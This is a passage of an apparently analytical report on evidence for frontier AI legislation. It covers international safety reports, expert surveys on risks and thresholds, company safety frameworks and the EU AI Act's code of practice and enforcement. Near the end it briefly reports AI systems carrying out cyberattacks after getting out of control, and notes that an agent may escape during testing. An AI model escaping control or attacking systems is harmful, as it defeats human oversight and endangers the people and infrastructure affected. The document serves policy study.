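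The limit probably helps explain why staff of rival companies, and scientists from China and the European Union, take part. They can agree that tests are unreliable without agreeing on who should act on that. The Center for AI Safety also left out detail to get wider agreement on its 22-word statement, though these reports leave out much less.

The 2026 Singapore edition calls for "stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms" so that developers adopt good practices, but it does not specify who would impose them. A companion report sets out ten principles for companies that build or use AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. The principles include giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it. The group has thus begun to agree on practice as well as on research. The companion report acknowledges that the evidence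 for the principles is uneven, and weakest for systems in which many agents interact.

### The comparison with the climate panel

The usual model for international panels on AI is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reports to governments on climate science. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew on the climate experience to argue that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action on AI. Like the AI panels, the IPCC reviews published research instead of doing its own, sends drafts to outside reviewers, takes nominations from governments and avoids prescribing policy.

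The IPCC's member governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists present. This is slow and tends to produce cautious sentences, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily disown it later. Bengio's team can finish a report in a year and write more bluntly because the chair settles disputes, but no government has accepted any particular sentence in it.

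The United Nations now has an AI panel with a more formal mandate. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly appointed 40 members whom the Secretary-General had recommended, in a recorded vote that the United States had requested. Before that, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed a middle course between the chair's ruling and the IPCC's unanimity. An advisory council could change the wording of a report by a two-thirds vote, and the report would carry notes of dissent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Its preliminary report came out in July 2026, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that clear evidence may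 arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. (How long lawmakers should wait for evidence is itself in dispute.)

The evidence on AI safety is also much less mature than the evidence on climate change. When the IPCC began work in 1988, scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air continuously for 30 years, and the basic physics was much older. The IPCC publishes its main assessments every five to seven years, and a review of AI models on that schedule would mostly describe products no longer in use.

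Company reviewers have no veto over the International AI Safety Report, but companies decide much of what its writers can learn. Climate scientists can measure sea temperatures without an oil company's permission, whereas much of the important evidence about frontier models exists only inside the firms that make them, including the training data, the results of internal tests and some models more capable than any on sale. Even the figure of 80 to 90 per cent for the automated intrusion came from the developer whose models the attacker had used.

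Climate negotiators also had a measurable quantity to limit. Governments, not the IPCC, chose the Paris Agreement's goal of holding warming well below 2°C, and they could do so because everyone measures global temperature in much the same way. AI has no equivalent measure of danger. Training computation comes closest, and many laws use it, but Bengio and colleagues point out that developers now improve results by using more computation when a model answers a question. Training thresholds don't count this additional computation.

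### What a legislator can use

Findings of fact are the easiest part of these reports to use in legislation. A bill could open with the finding that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and cite both series of reports for it. But legislators could accurately cite that finding in support of at least three different laws. One legislator might conclude that companies should not release powerful models until the tests improve. Another might require monitoring and incident reports after release, and a third might drop the testing requirement as a waste of money.

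A finding can also narrow a legal drafter's options without settling the choice. Bengio and colleagues explain that developers hold information about their models that governments lack, which is a good argument for some duty to disclose. They also accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep training data private, such as protecting intellectual property and security. The drafter still has to decide what to make public and what only a regulator should see.

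Drafters can also use the reports' vocabulary, but they must check each term. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" to mean risks from the spread of AI through society, and their chapter on them covers jobs and human autonomy. The EU's AI Act uses the same term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Someone who cited that chapter to support a duty under the Act would be citing evidence about employment and companion chatbots.

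The reports define loss of control to include only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. That definition is sensible for a scientific review of worst cases, but in a law on incident reporting it would require a company to notify the regulator only when the regulator could no longer do much about the incident.

The lists of unsolved problems are most useful for a spending bill, since a science ministry could fund the Singapore priorities almost as written. For a regulatory bill, they show where nobody can yet defend a precise number. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains difficult to say at what threshold a model would be likely enough to undermine control "to warrant mandatory mitigation". The 2026 Singapore edition lists defining clear, usable red lines as a research priority. The Global Call for AI Red Lines had asked governments to agree on such lines by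 the end of 2026.

A legislator who wants recommendations needs other sources, such as the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor. The two series also give little idea of how many experts hold each view. When Bengio and colleagues write that "some experts" consider loss of control implausible, the phrase could mean a handful of people or half the field. Only a survey can determine the number, whether an ordinary one or a Delphi study, where experts see each other's anonymous answers and may revise their own.

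## Surveys of experts on risks and safety measures

Surveys can measure how many experts hold a view, although the results depend on whom the researchers invited, who replied and how the questions were worded. Most surveys on frontier AI have asked either how likely various harms are or which precautions developers should take. Experts tend to give high estimates of the risks and strong support for the precautions. They agree much less on questions about the kind of detail a statute would have to specify.

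### 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. The core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, and an Australian bank paid for the study and reviewed its design. To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The team wrote to people on a list it had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks and let anyone volunteer through a public form. It invited 826 people from the list and by nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey.

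The panel answered in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. In the first round, experts gave ratings and could add their reasons. In the second, they saw the whole panel's ratings and reasons, without names, and could change their own ratings. The third round repeated this with the new results. In total, 214 people completed all three rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to contradict a famous colleague openly, and the repeated rounds give experts who misread a definition a chance to correct the mistake.

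Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. "Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion. "Catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something comparable in another area, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

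They did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments continue what they already do and add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations it stayed above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It was at least 5 per cent for every risk in both scenarios. These are the five risks that the panel rated most severe overall under business as usual:

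| Risk | Catastrophic harm by 2030, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | between 5% and 10% |

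The categories overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a bioweapon, the harm would fit both of the first two rows. Adding the figures together would be misleading, since one disaster could count under several headings.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. The intervals show roughly how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, but they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. The interval for false information extends below 10 per cent, so the count of 18 is uncertain. Only 34 people on the panel claimed expertise in environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above the line.

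An average also doesn't show how much experts differ. The average is 20 per cent whether ten experts all say 20 or eight say 5 and two say 80. The panel disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. For AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, the category closest to loss of control, the average estimate was about 17 per cent under business as usual and 9 per cent with mitigations. Some panellists commented that AI has no goals of its own, but the average doesn't show how many thought so.

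The severity scale has problems too. The team first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. A loss of $50 billion now falls between two levels. An expert could also expect "catastrophic" financial losses without expecting anyone to die. California's statutory definition covers only single incidents and sets much lower figures for deaths and damage, whereas the panel rated all the harm from a type of risk over five years. A legislator therefore can't quote 21 per cent as the probability of the event that the Californian law describes.

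Saeri and colleagues argue that, under many risk frameworks, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable and require action. This treats the averages as real probabilities, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. They chose specialists anyway because generalist forecasters would lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart, and they note that the panel's answers are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. But 20 per cent and 2 per cent also differ by a factor of ten, and a legislature might well respond differently to them.

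The panel came closer to agreement on who should deal with the risks. The team counted a rating as consensus when at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and most matched the median. By that test, the panel agreed for most risks that developers of general-purpose models were highly or primarily responsible. It also gave high ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. By contrast, when each expert picked the three risks that worried them most, no risk got more than 27 per cent. These responsibility ratings support putting duties on developers instead of users, though the team did not ask which measures would work or which developers should adopt.

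### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of the Delphi method called a Policy Delphi. This variant is meant to bring out the range of opinion, and the assumptions behind it, on policy questions without a single correct answer. The researchers, from the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku, invited 203 people who work on European AI policy. In 2024, 29 of them answered at least one of the two rounds, and 12 answered both. The team wanted more views and did not need them to converge, so it let new participants join in the second round and did not require anyone to reconsider earlier answers.

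In the first round, participants rated some possible developments on both how desirable and how likely they were. They thought greater citizen participation in AI governance was desirable but less likely. An ordinary scale from "disagree" to "agree" doesn't separate these judgments, so a low score could mean that people dislike a policy or that they don't expect it to happen.

Even this panel agreed that whether European AI rules last will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical detail. If so, legislatures should give funding the regulator priority over perfecting definitions. But 29 people, at most three of them from industry, are too few to establish what European specialists in general believe.

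### Approval for a long list of practices

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI found that 98 per cent of 51 experts favoured testing for dangerous capabilities. They had invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society in spring 2023. Those who replied rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). "AGI labs" meant companies that aim to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks.

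On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each statement, and fewer than 5 per cent of all ratings expressed disagreement. One of the most popular statements was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models", with 98 per cent in favour. The least popular was that labs should notify other labs before releasing a powerful model, though its average rating was still positive, at 0.4. The researchers could not tell whether respondents thought this undesirable or merely unrealistic. Separate scales for desirability and feasibility, like those of Ojanen and colleagues, would have captured the difference.

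A year later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked the narrower question of whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks taken from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, risks to public health and safety such as chemical and biological weapons, and harmful bias. Of the 303 specialists invited, 76 gave complete answers.

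Support for third-party audits now ranged from 62 to 87 per cent, depending on the risk. Support for reporting safety incidents was slightly higher, at 70 to 91 per cent. The audit figures are lower than in 2023 partly because it is easier to agree that a company should do something than that doing it will reduce a particular harm. Respondents also commented that auditors have no standard methods, and that an audit before release may miss harms that build up slowly. Still, almost two-thirds of respondents included audits when they had to choose the ten most effective measures.

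### From a general limit to a number

In the 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues asked whether labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The average score was 1.6 out of 2, but respondents didn't have to say which capabilities would be dangerous enough, so the result doesn't tell legislators when to require a pause.

Uuk and colleagues asked experts about a measure under which a third party, such as a regulator or standards body, would set limits on risk or capability, and developers would halt work immediately when a model crossed one. Between 51 and 78 per cent of respondents agreed that this would reduce the risks.

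The limits themselves were the subject of an Oxford white paper, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Its authors invited 379 people in autumn 2024, about 70 per cent of them from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers from outside it. The 166 who took part could rate 98 statements on the same scale from −2 to 2. A "risk threshold" in this survey is a limit on how probable and how severe a harm may be. These are some of the average scores:

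| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Panels of governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
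| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Respondents wanted a limit and wanted outsiders to check it. They strongly opposed letting companies set it themselves. They also opposed letting governments set it alone, which weakens the case for citing the survey in support of a statute that specifies a number, since the legislature would have chosen that number by itself. A law that creates a panel and requires it to set the limit would fit the answers better.

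The panel would then have to choose the risk limit. Three methods for doing so got similar, lukewarm support: asking experts what risk they find acceptable (0.63), borrowing limits from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (0.61), and weighing costs against benefits (0.59). These methods could produce very different limits. One taken from aviation would probably be strict, while a cost-benefit analysis could allow a lot of risk if the panel believed that AI was about to cure major diseases.

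Agreement drops similarly on what should happen when a system exceeds the limit. Respondents strongly supported further scrutiny before release (1.49). They averaged zero on a statement that, because risk estimates are unreliable, exceeding a risk threshold should not trigger a strict rule such as a ban on deployment. They gave more support to pausing development and deployment when the limit concerned what a model can do, which the survey called a red line (1.27). That favours defining the limit by capabilities, which at least does not require estimating a probability. But respondents also agreed that current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21), and that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which level of capability (1.13).

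None of these surveys asked experts what likelihood of catastrophe they would accept. The 10 per cent line in the 2026 Delphi study comes closest to such a threshold, but Saeri and colleagues chose it as a convenient reference level for comparing risks, and the panel was estimating how likely catastrophes were.

Support for third-party audits also depends on who may carry them out. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for having accredited third parties verify whether systems exceed thresholds (1.28), but a version that also allowed unaccredited auditors scored only 0.46. The 98 per cent who approved of audits in 2023 did not have to consider accreditation, but someone drafting a law would have to decide who accredits the auditors and what to do until there are enough accredited auditors.

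### Who answered, and what they stood to gain

All the research teams relied heavily on their own judgment of who counts as an expert. For the 2023 survey, Schuett and colleagues concede that their list probably leaned towards people they knew. Of the 33 respondents who allowed their names to appear, 11 worked at Google DeepMind. The researchers reply that the field was small and that the 92 people they invited included many of its leading figures. That is a fair defence if the aim is to learn what AI safety specialists think, but the survey doesn't show what safety engineers from aviation or nuclear power would say. The researchers suggest including such people in future.

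People who worry about AI are more likely to spend an hour answering questions about its dangers. Uuk and colleagues found that people from industry made up 17 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results towards caution. The paper's first three authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. Only nine panellists in the Delphi study came from frontier AI companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks they study.

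As with the two series of panel reports, agreement between these surveys is not fully independent, because some of the same people were involved. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, answered the thresholds survey, as did Markus Anderljung, who helped write the 2023 survey, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. Casper is also an author of the Delphi study, many of whose authors were on its panel.

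In a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents from AI labs agreed with the proposed practices more than any other group did, although company staff have an interest in what the rules require. Their average score was 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. Schuett and colleagues take this to mean that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. But some of the survey's statements came from what labs already did or had announced, so company staff were partly approving their employers' own policies.

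The gap reversed when a statement involved the government. Lab staff rated notifying a state authority before release at 0.5 and academics rated it at 1.5, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues report clearer differences in the thresholds survey. Private-sector respondents slightly opposed using training computation to identify systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents supported it (0.79). Private-sector respondents were also much less supportive of telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold (0.5 against 1.33).

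Self-interest probably explains some of this, but perhaps not all of it. Many people outside industry also doubt that training computation is a good measure of danger, and the statement that some thresholds should use it was the most divisive of the 98. The private-sector group included people from IBM and the consultancy PwC, so its answers did not come only from frontier developers. Others also had something to gain, since the named respondents include staff of Holistic AI and PRISM Eval, firms that assess AI systems and would get business from a law requiring outside checks.

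### Measures without a price

It is easy to agree with a safety measure when nobody mentions the trade-offs. The median respondent to the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues finished in 11 minutes, and respondents suggested adding 50 practices to the 50 listed. A company that adopted all 100 would have to take staff and money from other work, possibly including safety research, but the survey did not ask anyone to choose. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement. They call this "a feature, not a bug", because broad support shows which ideas are worth working out in detail. That seems right for a research agenda, but legislators have to vote on the details, and some of the support may disappear once those are specified.

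Uuk and colleagues told respondents to suppose that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This let respondents compare the measures on their merits, but it also assumed an answer to the question the European panel considered most important, whether authorities will implement and enforce the rules. The researchers acknowledge that respondents who agreed a measure could reduce a risk did not necessarily support adopting it, and that the survey may have overestimated how much the measures would achieve in practice.

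The Delphi study has the opposite problem because it describes its "pragmatic mitigations" as cost-effective but doesn't define them. One expert may have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would distort the answers. The panel's average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent with these mitigations, but a legislator cannot tell which measures the experts had in mind.

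Uuk and colleagues asked respondents to choose ten measures out of 27, which at least made them leave some out. Researchers could also state a drawback of each measure, for instance by asking whether developers should commission an outside audit if it delays every release by three months. Some respondents would presumably still say yes, and their answers would be better evidence for a legal requirement than the 98 per cent approval of audits in 2023.

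## Company pledges and the European code of practice

The experts in these surveys mostly approved of precautions that others would have to pay for. AI companies have publicly promised to take many of the same precautions at their own expense, and European law now builds on those promises. The most demanding promise is to hold back any model that is too dangerous. Companies made it at a summit in 2024 and wrote it, in varying forms, into their own policies. A version is now in a European code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law.

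### The promise made in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. Several of the American companies had made looser pledges at the White House in 2023.

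AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes "intolerable" unless the company reduces it. It would also explain how the company chose the thresholds, how it would keep its models below them and what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk back down.

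Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. One signatory might set its threshold at a model that helps a biology student make a known pathogen, and another at a model that helps experts invent a new one. The first company would then have to withhold a model that the second could release without breaking its pledge.

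From the start, the pledge has also allowed signatories to change their approach as the science develops, provided they publish the change and their reasons.

### Twelve frameworks compared

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, proposed frameworks of this kind in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the Seoul commitments had 20 signatories by December 2025, and 12 companies had published a framework. Six of the original 16 signatories were missing from METR's list of those companies, ten months after the deadline to publish: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

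METR looked for nine elements in the 12 frameworks:

| Element | Frameworks that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Oversight of whether the company follows its framework | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |
| Security against theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
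| A schedule for testing | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

All 12 companies explain how they will revise their frameworks. Only eight say when they would stop developing a model, although that was part of the Seoul promise.

The table shows whether each element is present, not how strong it is. xAI counts as having thresholds, but its framework introduces them as measures that the company "may utilize". Companies with firm thresholds also measure danger differently. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help towards a biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Meta's threshold presumably gets harder to reach as other companies' models improve, because an attacker could find the same help elsewhere.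 OpenAI's threshold does not shift in this way because its baseline is fixed.

The frameworks also cover different risks. Most include biological weapons and cyberattacks, and half include AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind's adds harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Meta's covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it leaves out loss of control.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the strength of the same 12 companies' frameworks, using 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. The grades depend on how closely the evaluators think AI companies should resemble nuclear operators, and a framework can describe less than a company actually does. The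 grades also predate the revisions that companies made in 2026. Even so, the low scores are a reason for legislators to be cautious about writing "current industry practice" into law.

### Four duties and a code

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model above its compute threshold is one of them. Article 55 gives the companies that provide these models four duties:

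- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

These are principles rather than precise rules. The Act does not define an adequate evaluation or an acceptable risk. European legislators left those definitions to a code of practice, which is easier to revise than a statute.

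Thirteen independent experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with identifying systemic risks, technical ways to reduce them, and company governance. About 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, and model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Participants did not vote, so the chairs decided which comments to accept, much as Bengio does for the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chaired the group on technical measures, and Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair of the governance group. The code therefore came from the same small group of people who wrote and answered several of the earlier reports and surveys.

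The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for the most advanced models, and the final safety chapter has ten. The smaller number doesn't necessarily mean the text got weaker, because drafters can merge commitments. A more important change for enforcement was that the third draft dropped key performance indicators, which the AI Office could have measured, and relied on more precise reporting duties instead.

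### What the safety chapter requires

The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter includes most of what companies promised in Seoul and gives them less freedom to interpret it.

A signatory to the European code must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The signatory must consider four risks, even if it doesn't consider them important: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it must define measurable levels of risk based mainly on what the model can do. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached.

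The company may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining the decision on each model, normally before release. It must report serious incidents within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

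The chapter also requires the outside evaluation that most surveyed experts favoured, with two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, such as an earlier one that has been through the full process. It also does not need them if it looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. The chapter's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days.

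There is a shortage of evaluators, but the company itself runs the search for them and judges whether its new model is as safe as the old one. Because an exception of this kind depends on the company's own findings, it needs an active regulator. Legislators could have required the AI Office to keep a list of qualified evaluators, so that a company would have to approach the people on it before claiming to have found nobody.

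### Who signed, and what a signature changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. METR's list included no framework from Mistral, but the code Mistral has now signed requires one from any company with a model above the Act's threshold.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported the decision. The company supported the safety part but complained that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused altogether, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It had signed in Seoul and published a framework, so it was willing to make safety promises in its own words, but not to accept the Commission's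 version of them. Samsung, Naver, G42 and Zhipu also signed in Seoul and are absent from the Commission's list.

Signing is voluntary, but the four duties bind Meta as much as OpenAI. A signatory can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, and the AI Office mostly has to check whether it does. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that hasn't signed must demonstrate compliance by other means, which in practice means arguing that its own methods are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A signatory that departs from the code has not automatically broken the law, but it has lost its easiest way of showing that it complied.

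The arrangement gives legal weight to a text that not everyone has agreed to. European legislators could impose the duties, and the code's drafters could describe good practice, without Meta's consent.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand documents, examine models and order corrections. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and for a large developer the percentage sets the maximum. Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026) reports that the Commission also adopted procedural rules for getting access to models in July 2026.

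The EU has few people to enforce its AI rules. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) puts the new team at 38 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the EU AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

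The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, a few weeks after security incidents at several leading developers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier report that OpenAI had notified the EU of one of the incidents, a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, under the Act's reporting duty.

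In October the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks by AI systems that had got out of control, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) called this an investigation and reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the duties apply to models on the European market, but an agent may escape during a test of a model that is not yet on sale. None of these reports mentions a fine. In late November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

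### How companies revised their promises

Companies have kept publishing frameworks, but they often change what is in them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

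Anthropic has put nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, into effect since 2023, five of them in 2026. Some changes followed the company's lapses. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval between tests to six months. The company said the short interval had led to rushed and weaker tests. That may well be true, but a regulator would probably not let a company double a deadline after missing it.

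The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy had tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities. The company had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped this pledge.

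Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations for the industry.

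Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 rate into one. The company will delay if it is clearly ahead of every competitor and can't make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level can make such a case and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is careless, which is the case that worries most people.

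Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models had been released by the time they ended. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and done less about safety than the company had hoped. Third, some of the future requirements were impossible for any company to meet alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible".

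A collective action problem underlies these reasons. If a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one may lose its ability to do research on frontier models. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, accept in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this problem is real. They also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause.

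The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version widened the exception to cases where a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding.

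In place of the pledge, Anthropic added public safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, but came to think that this openness compensates for some of what the company gave up. They still expect that a published report of an unacceptable risk would alarm people much less than a pause, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. Both points seem right, the first because a pause costs the company money, which gives outsiders reason to believe its warning.

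Anthropic can still choose to pause development, and it revised the policy in April 2026 to make this clearer. Two of its three reasons for dropping the pledge support legislation, since a law, unlike a company policy, can bind competitors. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's first reason should worry legislators more, because a threshold would be just as hard to test in a statute as in a company policy.

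### A duty the company can rewrite

A law can require each company to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California's 2025 statute does. This appeals to legislators because companies have already agreed to the content. But a company can avoid breaking such a law by changing its framework before it acts. Suppose a company commits in its framework not to release a model that gives real help with nerve agents. Releasing such a model would break the law, unless the company first replaced that commitment with a promise to publish a report on the risk.

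Such a law also makes strict commitments riskier than vague ones, because a company can be fined for falling short of its own framework. Companies can protect themselves by keeping a separate document for legal compliance. Anthropic, for example, meets its statutory duties through its Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy without changing the document that regulators enforce. As a result, the policy that outsiders read and grade most closely may not be the one with legal force.

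The European system gives companies less discretion. Article 55 applies whatever a company's framework contains, and the code sets a minimum for the framework. After Anthropic removed its pledge in February 2026, its signature on the code still committed it to proceed with a model only if the systemic risks were acceptable. But Anthropic still decides what it considers acceptable, and the AI Office would have to be willing to dispute its judgment.

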